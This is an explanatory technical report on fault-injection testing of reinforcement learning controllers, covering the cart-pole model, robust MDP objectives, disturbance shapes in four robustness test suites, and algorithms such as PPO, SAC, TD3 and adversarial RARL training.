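# Testing the robustness of reinforcement learning controllers to action, observation and dynamics disturbances

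## What is disturbed, and what does robustness mean here?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions on a system, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. In continuous control the actions are real numbers, such as the force on a cart or the thrust of a motor. Engineers usually train the controller in simulation, where a crash does no damage, but the simulation omits some of the real machine's imperfections. Real sensor readings contain errors, motors deliver only roughly the commanded force, and parts weigh a little more or less than the code assumes.

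Fault injection tests a trained controller by adding a disturbance of known size at a known point and recording how performance falls as the disturbance grows. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on four learning algorithms, two of them designed for robustness. The controllers coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics, and the two robust algorithms performed about as well as the two ordinary ones. Interpreting either result requires knowing exactly what was disturbed and what counted as robust.

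### The control loop and the cart-pole

At time step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$. The policy $\pi$ takes the observed state and returns an action $a_t$. The physics then moves the system to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the controller receives a reward. A transition rule $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. This model is called a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

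The total reward from one run, or episode, is the return. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes its expected value as a function of two things, the policy and the transition rule:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that $\pi$ and $P$ together can produce. The factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good $\pi$ with $P$ fixed, whereas a robustness test holds $\pi$ fixed and changes its environment.

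The standard small example is the cart-pole. A cart slides along a straight track, a hinge joins a pole to the cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a simulation suite for comparing controllers, describe its state with four numbers: the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot x$, and the pole's angle from vertical $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot\theta$. The action is a single number, the force $F$ on the cart. Their equations of motion for the case without friction, rearranged so that $F$ appears only once, are

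$$F=(m_c+m_p)\,\ddot x+m_p l\,(\ddot\theta\cos\theta-\dot\theta^2\sin\theta)$$

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,l\,\ddot\theta+\ddot x\cos\theta=g\sin\theta$$

where $m_c$ and $m_p$ are the masses of cart and pole, $2l$ is the pole's length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first equation gives the force that a particular motion of cart and pole requires. The second describes the pole and does not contain $F$ at all. Its right-hand side is gravity tipping a leaning pole further over, which is why the upright position is unstable. The term in $\ddot x$ is the controller's only remedy: if the pole leans right, the cart has to accelerate to the right, fast enough to get back underneath it. As UCSB's *Cart-pole system* (2010), a set of lecture notes, points out, the system has two degrees of freedom and one actuating force. Engineers call such a system underactuated. (Those notes measure the angle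 in the opposite direction, which flips some signs.)

The simplest reward for this task is 1 for every time step in which the pole stays within a set angle. The episode ends when the pole leaves that range or time runs out, so the return is the number of steps the pole stayed within range.

### Where the faults go in

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, give a form of the disturbed loop general enough to cover most of the literature. One step of it runs

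$$\tilde s_t=D_s(s_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t),\qquad \tilde a_t=D_a(a_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,\tilde a_t)$$

The function $D_s$ alters the measured state before it reaches the policy, and $D_a$ alters the command before it reaches the actuator. The transition rule $P$ may also differ from $P_0$, the rule of the undisturbed, or nominal, simulation. The last expression contains the true state $s_t$ and the altered action $\tilde a_t$ because the cart's motion depends on its actual state and the force applied to it, not on the measurement or the policy's command.

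Each type of disturbance has familiar physical causes. An observation disturbance is sensor error. On the cart-pole, Glossop and colleagues add it to all four measurements, which are cart position (m), pole angle (rad), cart velocity (m/s) and pole angular velocity (rad/s). Their action disturbance is an extra force on the cart along the track, in newtons, and it represents a motor that does not deliver the force the controller commanded. Their dynamics disturbance is a tap on the top of the pole, and for a drone it is wind.

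Delay, a common actuator fault, is harder to express in this notation. A delayed motor executes the command from several steps ago, so $D_a$ would need a record of past commands, or the state would have to include the commands still in the queue. Gu and colleagues also allow a fault in the reward that the agent receives. Such a fault can disrupt learning, but it cannot affect a policy that has finished training, because the policy does not take rewards as input.

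Dynamics disturbances are either external forces or parameter mismatches. An external force, like the tap, adds a term to the equations of motion. A parameter mismatch changes a constant in the existing terms, for instance when the policy is trained with one pole length and tested with another. Gu and colleagues instead distinguish between the robot's own body and its surroundings, so they count a slippery floor, like wind, as an "external disturbance". In this report, friction is a parameter, so a slippery floor is a parameter mismatch.

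Robustness also depends heavily on how the disturbance is chosen. Random noise comes from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the controller is doing. An adversary here is a second learner that is rewarded when the controller does badly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared the two under the same limit on how far any sensor reading could move. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a policy trained with the standard algorithm PPO had an average return of 7,117 with clean sensors and 5,486 with uniform random noise. Against the learned adversary its average return was −660, because the robot ran backwards. So a claim that a controller tolerates sensor errors up to some size means little without knowing how the errors were chosen. Many tests use disturbances between these extremes, such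 as a sudden constant push, which is neither random nor aimed at a weakness.

The last distinction is whether a tester disturbs only the finished controller or also disturbs it during training. Glossop and colleagues mostly disturbed finished controllers, although the two robust algorithms they tested train against an adversary by design. Disturbances applied only at test time measure whatever robustness a policy acquired incidentally, while disturbances during training push the policy to become robust.

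### How the three sites relate

The three sites are labels for where a tester intervenes, and they overlap more than the labels suggest. Take an action disturbance that adds a random error $w$ to each command. A command $a$ in state $s$ now leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[P_0(s'\mid s,a+w)\big]$$

which is simply another transition rule. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, prove something similar for an adversary that takes over the controls with probability $\alpha$ at each step. Each possible adversary policy $\bar\pi$ produces a transition rule $(1-\alpha)P_0+\alpha P^{\bar\pi}$, and the controller's task is to do well under the worst of them. The reward changes along with the physics, since it depends on the action that the system really executes.

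The converse is false, because some changes in the physics do not amount to any action disturbance. The cart-pole equation without $F$ shows this. No error in the cart's force can break that equation, because the force does not appear in it. A horizontal tap of force $f$ on the tip of the pole does break it, by adding $2f\cos\theta/m_p$ to the right-hand side, and so does a wrong pole length. A wrong mass does not, because neither mass appears in the equation. A cart that is heavier by $\Delta m$ moves exactly as the nominal cart would under an extra force of $-\Delta m\,\ddot x$, so this dynamics disturbance has the same effect as an action disturbance. On a drone that can only move up and down, even wind is equivalent to actuator error. Yuan and colleagues give the drone's equation as $\ddot z=T/m-g$, where $T$ is the thrust, and a vertical gust enters it just as an error in the thrust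 would.

This equivalence also underlies one of the main robust algorithms. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat modelling errors as extra forces. High friction, for example, is treated as a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. They expected a policy trained against an adversary's forces to carry over to changed masses and friction. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on where the adversary can push. In their pendulum task, the adversary pushes on the middle of the pendulum rather than on the cart, so it can at least produce effects that no action disturbance can.

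Observation disturbances leave the physics unchanged, but the controller loses information. If the policy and the sensor error are both given, the outcome is straightforward. The policy computes its command from the wrong state, so the wrong force is applied to the cart. It is harder to determine what the best policy would be.

A standard result is that every ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state and always takes the same action there. Tessler and colleagues show that this still holds when an adversary sometimes replaces the policy's action with its own, but that the best policy may have to randomise if the adversary instead mixes its own action into every action the policy takes.

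Even less of the result holds when observations are disturbed. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example with three states, in which the adversary reports the first state as the second and the other two as the first. The policy that is optimal with clean observations then takes the wrong action in every state and receives no reward, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected by the false reports and receives some. They also prove that, against the strongest adversary, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, even among policies that randomise.

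Memory can help a controller cope with disturbed observations. From a single noisy reading of the pole's angle, the controller cannot tell a small lean from a small error, but it can from a series of readings, because real leans follow the equations of motion. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues shows that if the observation adversary follows a fixed rule, the controller faces a partially observable MDP, where it must infer the state from evidence. Such problems typically call for policies that use history. If an adversary with a fixed rule applies forces instead, the problem remains an ordinary MDP. On a small grid with traps, where the adversary could misreport the agent's position by one cell, the usual optimal policy repeatedly walked into a trap, while a controller with eight internal memory states got close to a perfect score.

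On simulated robots, memory helped less consistently. With PPO training against a learned adversary, a network with memory earned a return of 716 under the worst attack on Ant, a four-legged robot, compared with 33 for a network without memory. Without adversarial training, memory did not reliably help. It improved the worst-case return on Ant from −872 to −513 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from −660 to −886. A policy may therefore need memory, but it still has to learn how to use it.

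The contrast with dynamics disturbances is only partial, however, because a wrong mass is also hidden from the controller. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats unannounced changes in physical parameters as a kind of partial observability, alongside noisy states. If the pole is longer than usual for a whole episode, a policy with memory could use evidence of this from the first few seconds.

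### Robustness, average and worst

Robustness here means maintaining performance under disturbance without further learning. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a suite for robust reinforcement learning, uses that condition to distinguish robustness from resilience. Under this definition, a controller that fails with a heavier load and recovers after an hour of retraining is not robust.

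The definition leaves open how to add up performance over many possible worlds. One answer is to average. Given a probability distribution $\mu$ over transition rules, the average-case objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[R(\pi,P)\big]$$

Domain randomisation, which trains a policy across simulations with randomly drawn parameters, pursues this objective. The other answer is to take the worst. Given an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of transition rules, the worst-case objective is

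$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} R(\pi,P)$$

An MDP with such a set is a robust Markov decision process. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game in which the agent picks actions to raise the reward and an opponent, called "nature" in the literature, picks the transition rule from the set to lower it.

The average and worst-case objectives can rank the same controllers differently. Suppose controller A balances a short pole for 250 steps, a medium one for 250 and a long one for 130, while controller B balances each for 200. A has the higher average, 210 steps to 200, but B has the better worst case, 200 steps to 130. Both rankings are valid, and which one matters depends on the consequences of the pole falling.

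Pinto and colleagues object that optimising the average return assumes a known distribution over the parameters, and that many policies trained this way are likely to fail in a different environment. Zouitine and colleagues agree that domain randomisation does not optimise the worst case, but add that engineers have used it convincingly in applications. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of returns, is a compromise between the average and the worst case, and Pinto and colleagues start from it. CVaR equals the mean when the fraction includes all returns, and moves towards the minimum as the fraction shrinks.

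A weakness of the worst-case objective is that it depends heavily on the choice of set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) follows the common practice of including every rule within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. If $\rho$ is too small, the set leaves out faults that will occur. If it is too large, the set includes rules under which no policy can balance the pole, so every policy has the same poor minimum and the objective cannot be used to choose between them. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) mentions less drastic methods that use a quantile over the set instead of its extreme.

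A robust MDP must also specify how freely nature can choose the dynamics. Suilen and colleagues distinguish static uncertainty, where nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones, from dynamic uncertainty, where they do not. A wrong pole length is static, while a gusty wind is closer to dynamic. They also call an uncertainty set rectangular if nature chooses independently for each state and action, and distinguish such sets from those in which its choices are linked. Much of the theory for computing solutions to robust MDPs relies on some form of rectangularity. But a pole has only one length, and changing it alters the physics in every state at once. A method that lets the length vary freely from state to state guards against worse disturbances than a wrong pole length can cause, and may be too cautious as a result.

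Neither objective guarantees safety. Yuan and colleagues write a safety constraint as $c(s_t,a_t)\le 0$ at every time step, for example that the cart stays on its track or that the force stays below a limit. Return adds up reward over the episode, so a high return can hide a violation. With the simple upright reward, a controller that keeps the pole up for a full episode under heavy disturbance collects the full return even if the cart slides past the end of the permitted track, unless the tester ends the episode there. A controller can also satisfy every constraint and perform badly, for instance by letting the pole fall at once in the middle of the track. Glossop and colleagues say a safe robot should both satisfy constraints and be robust to variation, but their experiments measure return.

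## How do test suites inject faults?

A robustness suite is a simulator with extra code that injects faults at points in the control loop. Glossop and colleagues ran their tests in safe-control-gym, whose cart-pole is simple enough to trace through one control step.

### One control step in safe-control-gym

Yuan and colleagues built the suite on PyBullet, the Python interface to an open-source physics engine called Bullet. They kept the calling convention of Gym, OpenAI's standard interface for reinforcement learning: the controller passes its action to a function called `step` and gets back an observation and a reward. The fault code runs inside that function, so a tester can switch faults on and off without touching the controller. On the cart-pole, one call goes like this:

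1. The policy reads the latest observation and commands a force $F_t$.
2. The code adds the action disturbance $d^a_t$, so the cart receives $F_t+d^a_t$ at its joint with the track.
3. PyBullet advances the physics. If the tester has asked for a dynamics disturbance, the code also applies an external force, such as a tap on the tip of the pole.
4. The cart-pole is now in a new true state $s_{t+1}$. The code adds the observation disturbance $d^s_{t+1}$ and returns $s_{t+1}+d^s_{t+1}$ to the controller.

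The controller gets no direct information about $d^a_t$ or the tap. It has to react to their effects, which first appear in the next readings.

The simulator updates the physics more often than the controller acts. Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 physics updates per simulated second. If the controller acts 50 times per simulated second, for example, each command lasts for 20 updates.

Besides the cart-pole, the suite has a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that only moves up and down, and another that moves in a vertical plane. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, an account of cart-pole tests for the Vector Institute in Toronto, lists a three-dimensional version too. The planar drone shows why the suite needs a separate place for external forces. Its motors work in two pairs, with thrusts $T_1$ and $T_2$, and its sideways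 acceleration is

$$\ddot x=\frac{\sin\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m}$$

where $\theta$ is its pitch angle and $m$ its mass. When the drone is level, $\sin\theta=0$, so an error in the thrusts cannot push it sideways until it has tilted. A sideways gust can, and a tester has to inject it as an external force.

Before an episode starts, the code can also randomize the initial state and the inertial parameters, which are the two masses and the pole length for the cart-pole, or the mass and moment of inertia for the drone. Glossop trained with random initial states but tested from a single fixed one, and did not vary the inertial parameters. The "dynamics" results from those tests are therefore about forces on the pole, and give no direct evidence of how controllers handle wrong masses or lengths.

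Yuan and colleagues also supply the equations of motion in symbolic form, because many classical control methods need a model of the system. This allows a different kind of parameter mismatch, with the error in the controller's model instead of the simulator. They gave two of their controllers a model that overestimated the parameters by 150%.

All these settings go into a plain-text YAML configuration file, and anyone with the file can rebuild the same task, constraints and disturbances. The file is enough to reproduce a step or an impulse exactly, but white noise also requires the same random seed, the number that initialises the random generator. Glossop's tests averaged 25 runs at each setting. From a fixed start, a deterministic policy facing a constant push would produce the same run every time, so any spread between runs would have to come from somewhere else, such as randomness in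 the policy's actions.

### Five disturbance shapes

A tester also has to choose how the disturbance changes over time. Yuan and colleagues describe three disturbance shapes for actions and observations (white noise, step and impulse), and Glossop also used sawtooth and triangle waves. In the table, $i$ counts control steps and the waves have no offset. The faults in the last column are examples.

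| Shape | Value at step $i$ | Settings | A real fault like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | A fresh random draw with mean 0 | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Electrical noise in a sensor |
| Step | 0 before step $i_0$, then $M$ for the rest of the episode | Magnitude $M$, start $i_0$ | A sensor knocked out of alignment |
| Impulse | $M$ for $w$ steps, otherwise 0 | Magnitude $M$, start, width $w$ | A brief power surge, or a knock |
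| Sawtooth | Climbs steadily to $A$ over $P$ steps, drops to 0 at once, repeats | Amplitude $A$, period $P$, sign, offset | A sensor error that builds up between recalibrations |
| Triangle | Climbs to $A$ over half of $P$, falls back at the same rate, repeats | The same as for the sawtooth | A load that sways back and forth |

Glossop started every step disturbance two time steps into the episode and made every impulse two time steps wide. For the waves, only the amplitude changed from test to test. The sign can differ between the components of one disturbance. In the sawtooth tests on observations, the errors in the cart's position and velocity went up while those in the pole's angle and angular velocity went down.

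The same number means something quite different from one shape to the next. A step of 4 N is a constant 4 N push. A sawtooth or triangle wave with an amplitude of 4 N and no offset averages 2 N, so it amounts to a constant 2 N push with an oscillation on top. White noise with $\sigma=4$ N averages zero, and much of it cancels out before the cart has moved far. Suppose each command lasts $\Delta$ seconds. Ignoring the pole and the controller's response, after $T$ seconds the noise has changed the velocity of a cart of mass $m$ by a random amount with standard deviation

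$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{T\Delta}}{m}$$

For a 1 kg cart at 50 commands per second, that is about 0.57 m/s after one second, compared with 4 m/s for the constant push. At 25 commands per second it rises to 0.8 m/s with the same $\sigma$, because each random force acts for longer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this kind of accumulation may have worsened the performance of one of their controllers, which ran at a lower rate than the others.

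Sensor errors have a similar problem with units. An error of 0.15 in every reading would be 15 cm in the cart's position but 8.6° in the pole's angle.

### A step force, worked through

One example is a step disturbance of 2 N to the right on the action, starting at time step 2. We assume for illustration that the cart weighs 1 kg and the pole is 1 m long and weighs 0.1 kg. The pole is upright, the cart is at rest in the centre, and the policy is commanding zero force.

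At steps 0 and 1 the cart receives the command unaltered. At step 2 the policy again commands 0 N, but the cart receives 2 N. The cart-pole equations then give $\ddot x\approx 1.95$ m/s² and $\ddot\theta\approx-2.9$ rad/s², so the cart accelerates to the right and the pole starts to fall to the left. The policy can respond only at step 3, when its readings first show the movement. It has to push left to bring the cart back under the pole, and the extra 2 N opposes it from then on. Glossop's episodes last at most 250 steps, so the fault lasts up to 248 steps.

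A controller that survives the first second still has to find a new resting point. The cart can stand still under an upright pole only if the total force on it is zero, so the policy must keep commanding −2 N. But a policy without memory that learned in the nominal environment will command roughly zero when everything is on target. It commands −2 N only when some reading is off target. Near the upright position, such a policy behaves roughly like the linear rule

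$$F=k_x x+k_v\dot x+k_\theta\theta+k_\omega\dot\theta$$

At rest with the pole upright, the last three terms are zero, and $F=-2$ gives $x=-2/k_x$. The rule can stabilise the cart-pole only if $k_x$ is positive, which means the controller pushes a cart that is too far right even further right. This tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then follow it back to the centre. (Yuan and colleagues call the cart-pole "non-minimum phase", the engineering term for systems that have to start off in the wrong direction.) So a constant push to the right leaves the cart resting to the left of centre, by 20 cm if $k_x$ is 10 N/m. The pole is upright, but the controller still loses reward if the reward depends on the cart's position.

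An impulse of the same size lasts only two time steps, so the resting point stays at the centre and the controller only has to recover from the knock. This may be why Glossop's action tests used much larger impulses than step disturbances. One illustrated impulse is 110 N, while the illustrated steps are 2 N and 4.5 N.

### Sets of altered worlds in RRLS

safe-control-gym had a forerunner in the Real-World RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues published in 2020. It runs on MuJoCo, another physics engine, and its robots include a cart-pole and a humanoid. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of the two, both can disturb actions and observations and vary the initial state and the inertial parameters. The older suite can also disturb rewards. safe-control-gym adds external forces, along with the symbolic equations.

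In RRLS, the tester instead chooses an uncertainty set, and the suite generates test environments from it. Zouitine and colleagues provide six MuJoCo tasks: a four-legged robot (Ant), a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to stand up, and a pole on a cart. Each task has sets with one, two and three uncertain parameters, except the pole, which has no three-parameter set. For the hopper, the smallest set covers ground friction from 0.1 to 3.0, with a nominal value of 1.0. The second adds the mass of the torso, also from 0.1 to 3.0, and the third adds the mass of the thigh, from 0.1 to 4.0.

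To test a policy, RRLS places a uniform mesh over the set and runs the policy several times at each mesh point, keeping the parameters constant throughout each run. With ten values per parameter, a one-parameter set needs ten environments and a three-parameter set needs a thousand. The same environments provide both an average score and a worst-case score, but the worst-case score covers only the mesh points, and a policy might do worse between them.

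The choice of ranges matters as much as the mesh. Ant's torso has a nominal mass of 0.33 and a range from 0.1 to 3.0, so about 92% of that range is heavier than nominal, and an average over the mesh mostly measures how well a policy carries extra weight. For the hopper, Zouitine and colleagues list a nominal torso mass of 3.53, which lies outside their own range of 0.1 to 3.0. Every test robot in the hopper's two- and three-parameter sets therefore has a lighter torso than the nominal one. This is a legitimate test, but it doesn't measure robustness to small errors around the nominal model.

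A second group of sets contains forces instead of parameters. Zouitine and colleagues took these forces from the experiments on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) by Pinto and colleagues. Each force component can range from −3 to 3. Two components act on the hopper's foot, and six act on Ant's torso and two front legs.

RRLS makes its changes through wrappers, which are layers of code around the simulator. One draws new parameters between episodes, as domain randomisation requires. Another gives an adversary control over the parameters or forces, within the limits of the set. A third is for action disturbances, and it mixes the controller's action $a$ with an adversary's action $\bar a$:

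$$\tilde a=\alpha a+(1-\alpha)\bar a$$

Here $\alpha$ is the controller's share. At $\alpha=0.9$ the adversary contributes a tenth of every command.

RRLS has no wrapper for sensor errors. This is a significant gap because Glossop and colleagues found observation disturbances were one of the two kinds that were harder for their controllers.

### Disruptors in Robust-Gymnasium and OmniPiano

Gu and colleagues designed Robust-Gymnasium to cover all the fault sites in one suite. Its over sixty tasks include simple two-dimensional games, the MuJoCo robots, robot arms, dexterous hands, a humanoid and teams of cooperating agents. A tester picks a task and attaches one or more "disruptors", which act on the observation, the reward, the action or the environment.

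Disruptors can run in four modes, two of which work with any disruptor. Random mode adds Gaussian or uniform noise, and in adversarial mode another algorithm chooses the disturbance. The other two modes apply only to the environment. An internal shift changes the robot's body and might lengthen a torso from 0.3 to 0.5, while an external disturbance changes its surroundings and might move the table away from a robot arm or add a second arm that gets in the way. Gu and colleagues list changes to dynamics, states, actions and rewards for the MuJoCo robots, but only to states, actions and rewards for the dexterous hands.

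The tester also sets how often a disruptor acts: at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random times. Some of the changes in the physics are gradual. In one version of the Ant task, gravity follows

$$g_i=14.715+4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

where $i$ is a counter that advances during training. Gravity thus swings between its normal value of 9.81 m/s² and twice that, and never falls below normal. The wind varies in step with it, by 20% either way.

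Any algorithm can act as the adversary, and Gu and colleagues use a large language model. Their code sends the model the current state, the reward and a permitted range of noise, and the model returns a false state for the policy to act on. They prompted the model rather than training it on the controller's failures, so there is little reason to expect its attacks to be close to the worst possible. They compared it with uniform noise drawn from the range 0.2 to 0.8. Every error in that range is positive and the average is 0.5, so in the terms used for safe-control-gym, the noise is a step disturbance with some noise added.

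*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to a single family of tasks, in which one to five simulated robot hands play the piano. These tasks have between 23 and 111 action dimensions, compared with one for the cart-pole. The paper's main addition is a fixed severity scale, with low, medium and high levels for each of six targets: action, observation, reward, gravity, the friction between fingertip and key, and the hands' starting position. The levels are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for actions and observations, and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² for gravity. Glossop had instead tuned the range for each experiment by hand, up to the point where the controllers failed.

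Fixed levels make it easier to compare algorithms, because every algorithm faces the same faults, but they don't make it much easier to compare the faults themselves. The number attached to a level is the standard deviation for Gaussian noise, the half-width of the range for uniform noise and the size of the shift for a constant shift. A uniform distribution with a half-width of 0.10 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, so "medium" uniform noise is much milder than "medium" Gaussian noise. The levels also have no common measure across targets. The highest gravity level is a change of about 15%, far less than the doubling in Robust-Gymnasium, and the scale doesn't ensure that it is as severe as the highest level of action noise.

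### Faults that the suites leave out

The four suites that followed the Real-World RL suite compare as follows.

| Suite | Sites | Shapes | Robots | Adversaries | Parameter changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | Action, observation, dynamics | White noise, step, impulse, sawtooth, triangle | Cart-pole, quadrotors | An outside agent can set the external force | Masses, pole length, moment of inertia |
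| RRLS | Action, dynamics | None over time; constant worlds from a mesh or random draws | Six MuJoCo robots | Control forces, parameters or a share of the action | One to three masses or friction values |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Action, observation, dynamics; also reward | Gaussian and uniform noise, shifts, sine waves in the physics | Over sixty tasks, from walkers to robot arms | Any algorithm, including a language model | Gravity, friction, masses, body dimensions |
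| OmniPiano | Action, observation, dynamics; also reward | Gaussian noise, uniform noise, constant shift | One to five robot hands | None among its standard perturbations | Gravity, fingertip friction |

Some common hardware faults are missing from the table. When a motor fails completely, it produces no force, whatever the policy commands. An additive disturbance could imitate this only by equaling $-a_t$ at every step. None of the five disturbance shapes in safe-control-gym can do that, because they depend on time and not on the command. The additive noise and shifts in OmniPiano have the same limitation. OmniPiano's "injured finger" setting, which belongs to its safety tasks, still lets the thumb move but penalizes the policy when the thumb's motors use too much power.

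RRLS can approximate a weak motor. If the second action in its mixing formula is always zero, the robot receives $\alpha a$, which weakens every joint equally. Robust-Gymnasium's ready-made random options only add noise to the action, but its action disruptor can be any function of the current command, so a tester could write one that sets a single joint's command to zero.

None of the four groups describes a ready-made delay setting either. Simulating delay requires a record of past commands or readings. Gu and colleagues name time delays as one reason why observations go wrong, but their observation disruptor takes only the current state as input. Xu and colleagues use the same form.

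The suites only partly support drift, a slow and steady growth in an error. In safe-control-gym, a sawtooth with a period longer than the episode never resets, so it produces a linear drift in a sensor or motor. Robust-Gymnasium can vary the physics gradually, as in the gravity example. RRLS holds its parameters constant during standard tests, but a tester can change them mid-run with the function that sets them. OmniPiano's disturbances are either constant or sampled again each time, so they do not build up.

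All four suites have public code, and a programmer can add most of these faults with a short wrapper. Simulating a delayed sensor, for example, only requires a queue that stores the last few observations and passes on the oldest.

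## How do the tested algorithms work?

In their main experiments, Glossop and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, with two robust ones, RARL and RAP. Their supplementary tests added domain randomisation, WCPG and RAAC. Four more algorithms (TD3, action-robust training, M2TD3 and ATLA) are relevant because other robustness studies test or build on them. Most of the robust methods train a standard algorithm under some added difficulty.

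Nearly all of these algorithms train two neural networks, a policy and a critic. The critic estimates the return the policy will collect from a given situation onwards. Only the policy runs on the finished robot, so the extra computation that robust methods need is mostly limited to training.

### Three standard algorithms

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and compares the result of each action with the critic's estimate. The difference is the action's advantage, $A_t$. In each state, the policy samples an action from a probability distribution. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

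A batch of episodes is only a reliable guide to policies similar to the one that produced it, and one oversized update can ruin a good policy. PPO therefore maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where "clip" holds the ratio $\rho_t$ between the two limits. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an action with an advantage of 2. The expression grows as the action becomes more likely, but it stops at 2.4 once the action is 20% more likely than before, so there is nothing to gain from going further. For an advantage of −2, the gain stops once the action is 20% less likely. The limit doesn't protect mistakes, though. If an update makes a bad action more likely, the full penalty applies.

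SAC (soft actor-critic) changes the objective instead of limiting the update. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the policy's actions are and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. If the policy draws its force from a normal distribution, doubling the standard deviation adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the entropy. With $\beta=0.2$, that is worth 0.14 of reward per step, so the policy keeps trying varied forces unless precision earns more than that. Glossop and colleagues explain the entropy term as a way to explore more and avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. (It may also make the policy more robust.) SAC is "off-policy", which means that it stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly, while PPO needs fresh episodes from the current policy.

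TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is also off-policy, but its policy returns one definite action $\pi(s)$. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$, and training adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises $Q$. This has a weakness. If the critic is too optimistic about some action, the policy moves towards that action. TD3 therefore trains two critics towards the lower of their two estimates:

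$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j=1,2}Q'_j\big(s',\,\pi'(s')+\text{noise}\big)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the primes on $Q$ and $\pi$ mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from shifting at every step. If the two critics estimate 105 and 95, TD3 uses 95. The small noise keeps the target from relying on a narrow spike in the critics' estimates. TD3 also updates the policy less often than the critics, which is why its name includes "delayed". DDPG, an older algorithm, has the same basic design but only one critic.

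### RARL: an adversary that pushes

RARL adds a second policy, the adversary, which applies forces to the robot. At each step both policies see the true state, the controller chooses its command, the adversary chooses its force, and the simulator applies both. The controller receives $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. Pinto and colleagues train the pair in alternation:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
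2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes with both policies acting, and update the controller to raise its return. Do this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the controller. Run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower the controller's return, again a set number of times.
4. Return to step 2.

Pinto and colleagues ran 100 of these rounds for the pendulum and 500 for the other robots. While one policy is frozen, training the other is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the opponent as part of the environment, so any standard algorithm can do the updates. They used TRPO, PPO's more complicated predecessor.

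The adversary has to keep learning because the controller could otherwise memorise its pattern of disturbances. The main setting is the adversary's maximum force. With zero force, RARL reduces to the standard algorithm. With too much, the controller can never succeed, so it has nothing to learn from. Pinto and colleagues present this force limit as a substitute for the fraction in CVaR, because a stronger adversary steers training towards worse outcomes. The correspondence is only qualitative, so a limit of 3 N, for example, does not translate into "the worst 10% of returns".

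The ideal end point is an equilibrium, where neither policy could do better by changing alone. Alternating training may not get there. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) show the problem with a simple function, here with one constant filled in:

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+4xy$$

The controller picks $x$ to make $f$ large and the adversary picks $y$ to make it small. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. For a given $y$ the controller's best choice is $x=2y$, and for a given $x$ the adversary's best choice is $y=-2x$. If they take turns making their best choice, starting from $y=1$, they get $x=2$, $y=-4$, $x=-8$, $y=16$ and so on, moving further from the equilibrium each time. If they instead move at the same time, the controller up the slope of $f$ in $x$ and the adversary down its slope in $y$, with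 a step size of 0.1, they get about 11% closer to the equilibrium with every step.

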